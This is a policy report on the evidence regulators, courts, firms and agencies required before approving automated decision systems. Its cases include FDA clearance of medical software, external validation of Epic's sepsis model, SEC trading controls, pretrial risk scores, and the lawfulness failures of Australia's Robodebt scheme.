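# What Evidence Institutions Required Before Approving Automated Decision Systems

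## Who approves automated decisions and what counts as evidence

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a transaction, or that produces a score or recommendation that someone uses to decide. Examples include a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, a formula that rates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date, a camera system that matches a traveler's face to a passport photo, a filter that picks out benefit claims for investigation, and an algorithm that buys and sells shares without a trader handling the order. Some of these systems apply rules written by a person, while others use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from data.

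Before an automated decision system handles real cases, someone has to approve it. The approval may be a regulator's letter, a chief justice's order or a signature on an internal form. Approvers in different fields have asked for very different evidence, partly because of who they are and who bears the consequences when the system is wrong.

### Four kinds of approver

In the United States, software that meets the legal definition of a medical device needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The route depends on risk. Most of these devices are classed as moderate-risk and go through 510(k) notification, in which the maker compares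 the product with one already on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the maker must produce clinical evidence. The FDA judges a device as it is at the time of review, so a later change generally requires a new submission unless the agency has already accepted the maker's plan describing the change and how to test it.

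When this software errs, the patient is harmed first, by a missed tumor or an unnecessary biopsy. Hospitals and makers may pay later, through lawsuits or recalls. But the patient usually had no part in choosing the product, which is the usual argument for requiring an outsider's approval first. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt proposed extending this requirement to other dangerous algorithms, which a federal agency would have to find safe and effective for their intended use before sale. Tutt argued that machine-learning systems fail in ways their makers can neither predict nor explain, and that criminal law and lawsuits after the harm would not control them adequately.

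In trading, by contrast, firms certify their own controls under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker with direct access to an exchange must run automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or looks erroneous. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its exclusive control. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange unchecked and relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The rule was still in force in 2025, when the SEC sought to renew its record-keeping requirements. The European Union has separate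 rules for trading algorithms.

The firm is the first to lose money here, so it has a reason to be careful that few other approvers have. The SEC gave an example in which a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the market receives 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Errors on that scale can also hurt other traders and, in the commission's view, the financial system, so it required firms to have controls.

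Courts and legislatures approve the risk assessment tools (RATs) used in pretrial detention. After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant until trial, and in many American courts the judge sees a risk score computed from facts such as the defendant's record. A count from around 2019, *Many states require or recommend the use of a pretrial RAT*, found 13 states where a statute or court order required such a score and another 12 whose statutes allowed or recommended one. Approval can take the form of a single order. Arizona's chief justice signed one on May 7, 2015 that adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, statewide, according to Arizona Courts' *Pretrial Initiatives and Taskforces*. Indiana ran a pilot in 11 counties before its supreme court required a tool statewide from January 2020.

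Legal requirements for the tool also vary. *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022), a section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires the administrative director of the courts to approve the instrument, which must be objective, standardized and based on empirical data about missed court dates and danger to the community. The section does not require testing the instrument on New Jersey defendants. In California, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, lawmakers required every pretrial agency that uses a tool to validate it by July 2021 and to do so again at least every three years.

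Errors in a pretrial score can harm defendants who are jailed although they would have returned to court and hurt nobody, as well as people whom released defendants go on to hurt. Neither group chose the tool, and at least one attempt to hold its developer liable has failed. June Rodgers, whose son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days before, sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Krause (2020), writing for a federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that the score is not a "product" under the state's product liability law. Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), an account from the foundation's side, reports that the trial judge also said the score only informs a judge's decision. By that reasoning, a judge who acts on a wrong score is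 responsible for doing so, despite having neither built nor selected the tool.

Agencies that handle benefits and border control mostly approve their own systems. In the United States, the rules are in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use and write an impact assessment, an analysis of the system's purpose, data and likely effects. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these steps with a written justification, which must go to OMB within 30 days, and small pilots are exempt.

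Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or switch the systems off. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, while NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. The Department of Homeland Security, with more than 50 such uses, published its safeguards in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that one of these uses, a translation tool for immigration interviews, had been running for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

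In Canada, automated decision systems with a higher assessed impact need approval from a more senior authority. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version current in April 2024, a department first completes a questionnaire. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes it as having 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. The two lower levels need no special approval, level III needs approval from the department's head, and level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

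An agency's errors harm the people it makes decisions about. A claimant can lose income, and a traveler can miss a flight or lose the right to enter. The agency faces consequences later, if the person appeals and wins, and many people do not appeal. An agency that approves its own system is therefore deciding how much risk other people should bear, often while expecting to save money itself.

### Seven questions that evidence can answer

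"Does it work?" is too loose a question for an approver to ask. It helps to split it into seven:

1. Is the automated decision lawful?
2. Is the output accurate on past records?
3. Is it accurate in the place where the system will run?
4. Does the system work under field conditions?
5. What do people do with the output?
6. Does using the system improve outcomes?
7. What happens when it fails?

An accurate system can still be unlawful. New Jersey's statute bars the pretrial instrument from counting most marijuana charges as risk factors, even if those charges turn out to predict missed court dates. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, which is sensible because a legal defect can make all later testing a waste of money.

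Developers most often offer accuracy on past records as evidence, but that accuracy does not automatically carry over to a new place. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites studies that generally confirmed the accuracy of pretrial scores, including a statewide study in Kentucky and a federal study of more than 85,000 people. It also warns that performance varies widely with the tool's construction and setting, and notes that researchers want local validation, meaning a test on data from the place of use. Even good results on local data may not hold in the field. A face-matching system may do well on photographs of local travelers but badly in an arrivals hall with low sun and a queue. OMB accordingly tells agencies to test in real-world conditions as well as on stored data.

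Institutions have not always explicitly required even basic accuracy. Canada's directive required departments to test data and models for unintended bias before launch, but the clause did not mention accuracy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to the clause.

Outcome evidence shows that using a system changes what happens to people, and it needs a comparison with similar cases decided without the system. An accurate output has no effect if people ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it when they should not. The survey *Many states require or recommend the use of a pretrial RAT* reports that some places introduced a score and saw no change, or even a rise, in the number of people in jail before trial. New Jersey saw a large shift towards release, but it overhauled its whole pretrial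 system at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the score's effect.

Institutions need separate evidence about how a system fails, because one that is accurate on average can still do great damage. The SEC's pre-trade controls address this risk directly. OMB asks for a fail-safe where practicable, and for human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, but an appeal begins only after the harm and depends on the person harmed to pursue it.

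### Evidence from old records and from new cases

Retrospective evidence comes from existing records. A developer takes several years of closed files, hides the results, runs the system on them and compares its outputs with what happened. This is cheap and quick and allows large samples, but the files can be incomplete or wrong. Bail records show who missed court only among the defendants whom judges released, and nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. A benefits file may record a caseworker's conclusion about a claim, which is not always correct. A developer can also tune a system to the test data, knowingly or not, so that its score overstates how well it works. OMB warns agencies about this.

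To gather prospective evidence, the tester first writes down which cases will count, what the system has to achieve and when the test ends, and then follows new cases. Planning in advance keeps anyone from picking a flattering measure afterwards. A pilot without such a plan may provide useful experience, but it produces weak evidence. Prospective testing takes time, since a pretrial study, for example, has to wait for its cases to close. Local accuracy can be measured on old or new cases, but measuring field performance and staff behavior nearly always requires new ones.

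### Measuring accuracy

Approvers usually see both kinds of evidence as a few percentages. Suppose a benefits agency runs 1,000 claims through a fraud detection system, and 50 of them are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged claimants did nothing wrong. An approver who is about to stop payments to everyone flagged needs this last figure, even if the sensitivity and specificity a vendor quotes are accurate. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases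 that the system gets right, is even less helpful, because it is 89.5% here and would be 95% for a system that never flagged anybody.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common true cases are. If the system is moved to an office where 10 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 8 fraudulent claims and 99 honest ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. (In practice, sensitivity and specificity may shift too.) This drop is much of the reason for validating systems locally.

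Many systems give each case a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. In the first office, lowering the cut-off might catch 45 fraudulent claims instead of 40, but flag 190 honest claims instead of 95. Statistics cannot determine whether detecting five more frauds justifies wrongly suspecting 95 more people, and the answer may depend on who chooses the cut-off.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random true case scores above a random non-case, with ties counting half. It is calculated without choosing a cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 50 fraudulent and 950 honest claims form 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 means that the score puts 42,750 of them in the right order. Approvers can use the AUC to compare two scores on the same cases, but not to work out how many honest people the system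 will flag, which depends on the cut-off and on how common fraud is in that office.

### The approvers in five domains

The table shows who gives permission in each domain under the US and Canadian arrangements described above. A dash means that this kind of approver has no role in those arrangements.

| Domain | Regulator that must agree first | Firm that certifies itself | Court or legislature that adopts a tool | Agency that signs off its own system |
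|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | FDA, for software that counts as a medical device | – | – | Department of Veterans Affairs, for high-impact AI in its own care |
| Benefits | Canada's Treasury Board, at impact level IV only | – | – | The department that runs the program |
| Pretrial detention | – | – | State legislatures, chief justices and court administrators | Counties that adopt a tool without a state mandate |
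| Border control | Canada's Treasury Board, at impact level IV only | – | – | Department of Homeland Security; in Canada, the responsible department |
| Trading | – | Brokers with market access, under SEC rules | – | – |

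## Deciding whether a system needs approval at all

The permissions in the table above apply only to systems that the rules cover, and many consequential systems have gone into use outside those rules. Some were exempt by law. Others belonged to a category that lawmakers left off a list, or that a regulator planned to cover but did not. Someone still decided to deploy each system, but no rule specified what evidence that person should ask for.

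### The exemption for decision support software

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a medical device. One is clinical decision support, which gives doctors and nurses information or advice about a patient's care. Makers can therefore sell qualifying products without showing the FDA any evidence. They generally decide for themselves whether a product qualifies, a judgment the Congressional Research Service says can be difficult.

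The software has to meet all four of the act's criteria. In plain terms:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a monitoring device.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of its advice, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

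The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that a clinician who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions fails this criterion, because people tend to over-rely on automated advice, especially when they have no time to consider anything else. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device.

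The January document replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions not found in the act. The main change loosens the policy on software that gives one recommendation instead of several options. Such software still fails the FDA's reading of the third criterion, but the agency will not enforce device requirements against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the FDA's town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff stressed that the criteria themselves had not changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the agency had not sought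 public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is not binding, so makers who rely on it are relying on the FDA's current opinion.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model for predicting sepsis. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score could trigger an alert.

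As the FDA now interprets the exemption, a product like this does not qualify. The guidance lists, as an example of a device, software that analyzes patient information to detect sepsis and alert a clinician, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. The 2022 version contained the same example. Before that, such tools were in a gray area, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, which also reports that neither Epic's tool nor that of its rival Cerner had FDA clearance. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's tool by then.

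Those hospitals had the vendor's own evidence. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic quoted an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked that figure at the University of Michigan's hospital system. They compared the model's scores with a clinical definition of sepsis across 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 met the definition. The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about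 eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. Only 183 had not received them in time, so about one flagged hospitalization in 38 could have given staff useful information.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as explaining that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians miss some cases, and a model trained on their actions learns to predict the ones they have already noticed. Singh said Epic's analysis answered a different question, but he did not call it wrong. A hospital could have discovered this before using the model by asking Epic how it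 defined sepsis and dated its onset. It could also have run the model silently on its own patients for some months, since the Michigan study needed less than a year of records.

The model did better in some places than it did at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. So the vendor's figure was attainable, but a hospital needed a local test to know whether it would attain it.

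Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after they had switched to it. The new version beat the old one at every site. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

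| Health system | AUC | Cut-off needed for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The cut-offs matter most to an approver. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The study did not measure whether the alerts save lives. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in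 August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### A trading rule that regulators withdrew

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US exchanges for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required certain firms that traded by algorithm to register with the commission, even if they held no customers' money, and to put pre-trade controls on their orders. They would also have had to test new or altered code before trading with it and hand over their source code on request, without a subpoena. Firms would still have approved their own algorithms, as stockbrokers certify their own controls under the SEC's rule, but the regulator would have known who was running them and could have inspected the code.

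The proposal drew 54 comment letters, and 19 more after a public meeting in June 2016. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), objectors opposed registration, access to source code, which firms treat as a trade secret, and what they saw as one set of detailed rules for very different businesses. A few public interest groups complained instead that the rules were too general. The first draft required controls at three levels (the trading firm, its broker and the exchange). The commission cut these to two in November 2016, but commenters replied that the controls could still overlap and that the costs exceeded the benefits.

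In June 2020 the commission voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the rule was based on a false assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have made permanent a list of controls drawn up in 2015, before trading volumes grew by more than half. He also argued that exchanges understand their own risks better than a regulator does. Commissioner Brian Quintenz added that demanding source code without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional.

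The CFTC proposed three short principles instead and adopted them that December. They require an exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls, and to report significant disruptions to the commission. The rules and controls must be "reasonably designed". An exchange may make a firm test its systems before connecting, but the principles do not require the exchange to do so.

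Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the withdrawal and the new proposal, objected that the CFTC believed exchanges were already doing most of what the principles required. He cited a reported tenfold rise in message traffic in one heavily traded interest-rate contract in the autumn of 2019. The exchange raised its penalties and began disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought mandatory message limits could have prevented the episode. The episode also partly supports the majority, because the exchange noticed the problem and acted without an order from the regulator. But the exchange acted after the event, and the withdrawn rule was meant to produce evidence beforehand.

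### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires evidence before use for systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and machinery. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, law enforcement, border control and the courts. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and provide for human oversight.

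A maker may exempt its Annex III system from the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document that conclusion, and the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. For most Annex III uses the maker also checks its own compliance, so "high-risk" in the EU usually does not mean that a regulator has examined the system.

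Of the five fields covered here, only trading is missing from the lists. The act allows additions to Annex III for uses that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and an order to buy shares normally endangers none of these. A faulty trading algorithm loses money and can disrupt a market. The EU deals with those harms in separate rules on testing by trading firms.

The duties have not started yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and moved them to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives August 2, 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. If an agency buys a benefits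 system in 2027, the vendor may not yet have the documentation that the act will require, and the agency will have to ask for it in the contract.

### Whether algorithms need their own FDA

Tutt would close such gaps with a single federal agency, and much of its work would come before any approval. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by complexity, set standards for performance and design, and require varying degrees of disclosure. Only certain classes would need permission before sale, and film recommendation software would not. Tutt gives examples of failures that makers could not explain, including one by Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. When Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, its engineers could only guess why, and they had no ready way to stop it from repeating the mistake.

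The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, emphasized in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that an agency that can keep a product off the market can also make companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. The history of the Epic model supports this. The Michigan researchers, as quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*, complained that vendors' performance documents were confidential and had not been peer-reviewed. Their own study appeared three years after the model's release.

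But the FDA existed in 2018, and the model reached hundreds of hospitals anyway. A new agency would face the same dispute over every product near the edge of a class, and makers would have a reason to design and describe their products to fall outside it.

Opponents of prior approval worry more about delay. Bayesian Health launched in 2021 and in May 2026 became the first company with FDA clearance for a continuous sepsis monitor. According to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), the company spent years working with the agency on a reliable definition of sepsis, performance across different hospitals, missed cases and excessive alerts, all of which had been problems for Epic's first model. If such a tool saves lives, years of delay lead to deaths it could have prevented. Here the delay probably did little harm, because hospitals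 were using the tool before it was cleared.

A device could also be cleared without meeting every target, so a hospital can learn more from the study results than from clearance alone. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* summarizes a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The goal was for agreement with the reference diagnosis to exceed 80%, even at the low end of the margin of error, both for patients with sepsis and for those without. For patients with sepsis, agreement was 79.4%, with a low end of 74.2%.

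Liability, the usual alternative to prior approval, depends on the injured person discovering what went wrong. A patient whose sepsis a model missed may never learn that the model had scored them. Liability also failed in the New Jersey lawsuit over a pretrial score, because the court did not consider the score a product. Supervision looks more promising, but Tarbert's case for it relied on conditions in the markets the CFTC oversees. The CFTC deals constantly with a small number of exchanges, which have their own interest in orderly markets, and it can punish them. The FDA has no comparable relationship with the hospitals that choose models like the sepsis one. A runaway trading algorithm is also visible within minutes, whereas it took a research project to show that the sepsis model was missing two cases in three.

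The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the FDA which new powers it would need to monitor AI devices after release. Monitoring might reveal failures that a review before sale misses, and it would not delay useful products. It would still cover only software that counts as a device.

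## Checking that the automated decision is lawful

A public body may make only the decisions the law allows, and only in the way the law prescribes. These limits apply even when no rule requires anyone to approve the software. Checking them usually takes little work, because a lawyer needs only the statute and a description of the planned calculation. In Australia, government lawyers did this check in late 2014 and saw a legal problem with the planned calculation, but the government launched the system anyway and ran it for more than four years.

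### How income averaging produced false debts

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from July 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's own overview.

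Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. DHS had the fortnightly figures that recipients declared, while the tax office had totals from employers, often for a whole year. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 files a year in which these figures didn't match, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. They reviewed the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient instead got a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not answer, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their earnings.

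Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they claim benefits. A year has 26 fortnights, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (Real rates varied.)

| Per fortnight | 13 working fortnights | 13 idle fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
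| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The person declared all their income correctly and owes nothing, but the apparent debt over 13 fortnights without work is A$5,525, or about A$6,078 with the 10% penalty that DHS could add.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. An expert witness to the inquiry, writing for Austaxpolicy, singled out students, because the academic year and the tax year do not line up. DHS had evidence of the problem before launch. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). That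 figure does not show how large the errors were, but an approver who had seen it would have had good reason to ask.

### What ministers knew when they approved Robodebt

The robodebt proposal came from DHS compliance staff. In a June 2014 minute, they wrote that legislation was no barrier, relying on a section of the Social Security Act that permits a form of averaging in specific circumstances. The two officials who interpreted the section this way were not lawyers, and their interpretation was wrong. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), a DHS assistant director had reservations about putting the proposal forward before anyone had tested it with policy, legal or outside experts.

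A separate department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for benefits law. When DHS described the idea in October, DSS asked its lawyers about it. They advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS policy staff also warned that the amount might be wrong. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in an Australian law journal, reports that there is no evidence DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time.

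DSS sent DHS its objections in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, then removed every reference to averaging and to new legislation from a draft brief for ministers. After DSS responded, the final version of February 12 again stated that the scheme would need legislative change, but it did not make clear that averaging was the reason.

Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the brief on February 20, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By March 3, DHS had drafted a budget proposal stating that no legislation was needed. The version that went to a cabinet committee did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way income was assessed would not change. The committee approved it on March 25.

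Morrison read in February that the scheme needed new legislation, and in March that it did not. The proposal had barely changed in between. It still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The inquiry found that Morrison was not entitled to rely on the March version without asking why the advice on legislation had changed, and that by doing so he allowed Cabinet to be misled. It rejected his evidence that officials had described this kind of averaging as established practice.

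Other cabinet members had not helped develop the proposal and had less reason to be suspicious, but they could have asked to see the legal advice itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, include any legal advice on that point, and record whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central law office, has reviewed and agreed with the advice.

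The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the inquiry had referred to the Commission. It found that Withnell engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, did so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution because the admissible evidence was insufficient.

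### The warnings that followed

DHS tested the process on 2,600 people in May and June 2015, with staff doing by hand what the online system would later do. About 60% did not respond, far more than was assumed in the budget. Because DHS would average the income of people who did not respond, most of the debts could depend on averaging. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of DHS, but Withnell decided not to send it.

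The online system went into full operation in September 2016, when DHS moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. DHS asked people about earnings as far back as 2010, although it had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging.

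| Date | Warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The acting head of DHS asked for legal advice on averaging, which DHS had never obtained | The permanent head told staff to stop work on it, the inquiry found |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | DHS did not appeal, and continued to average other people's income |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the method was not permissible | DSS paid the bill but never had the advice finalized |
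| March 2019 | Government Solicitor lawyers found no statutory basis for the method in a case before the Federal Court | DHS took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt | DHS told its minister five weeks later, and averaging as the sole basis for new debts ended on November 19 |

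In early 2017 a DSS lawyer wrote a second advice, which accepted averaging as a last resort when a recipient had not supplied better information. DHS's chief counsel later defended the method, arguing that an official may rely on the best available evidence. But a yearly total is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless something else shows that the pay was steady, and a missing reply does not show that. The chief counsel's argument still has some appeal, because an agency has to decide somehow and people should not escape a genuine debt by ignoring letters. Michigan's unemployment fraud system also treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding against the claimant.

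The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, came closest to stopping the scheme. When the office asked about the scheme's legality in February 2017, DSS first sent only the second advice. When pressed, it also sent the 2014 advice, but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures, which they had been able to do from the start. DSS withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the scheme had not changed. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for two years. An approver with two conflicting legal opinions should ask for the instructions behind each one, because an opinion applies only to the facts the lawyer was given.

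### Refunds and compensation

The government closed the scheme altogether on June 30, 2020. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

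Refunds could not undo all the harm. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

A class action first settled for about A$112 million, which the government paid out in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The inquiry then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, which allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office. They alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

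The court did so on June 23, 2026, and allowed up to A$60 million more for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, SBS reported. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, they will receive roughly A$3,500 each on average.

### What two courts required public bodies to know

Robodebt had no proper basis in law. The Dutch government did have legislation for SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system it used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud by analyzing large amounts of data about citizens. But in February 2020, The Hague District Court held that this legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

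Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary by a civil rights group, explains that the intrusion by the system, SyRI, was disproportionate because SyRI was neither transparent nor open to control. SyRI also created a substantial risk of discrimination because the government used it in so-called problem neighborhoods. A lawyer who checked only whether parliament had authorized SyRI would have approved it. The lawyer also needed to check whether the government could show an outsider how SyRI selected people.

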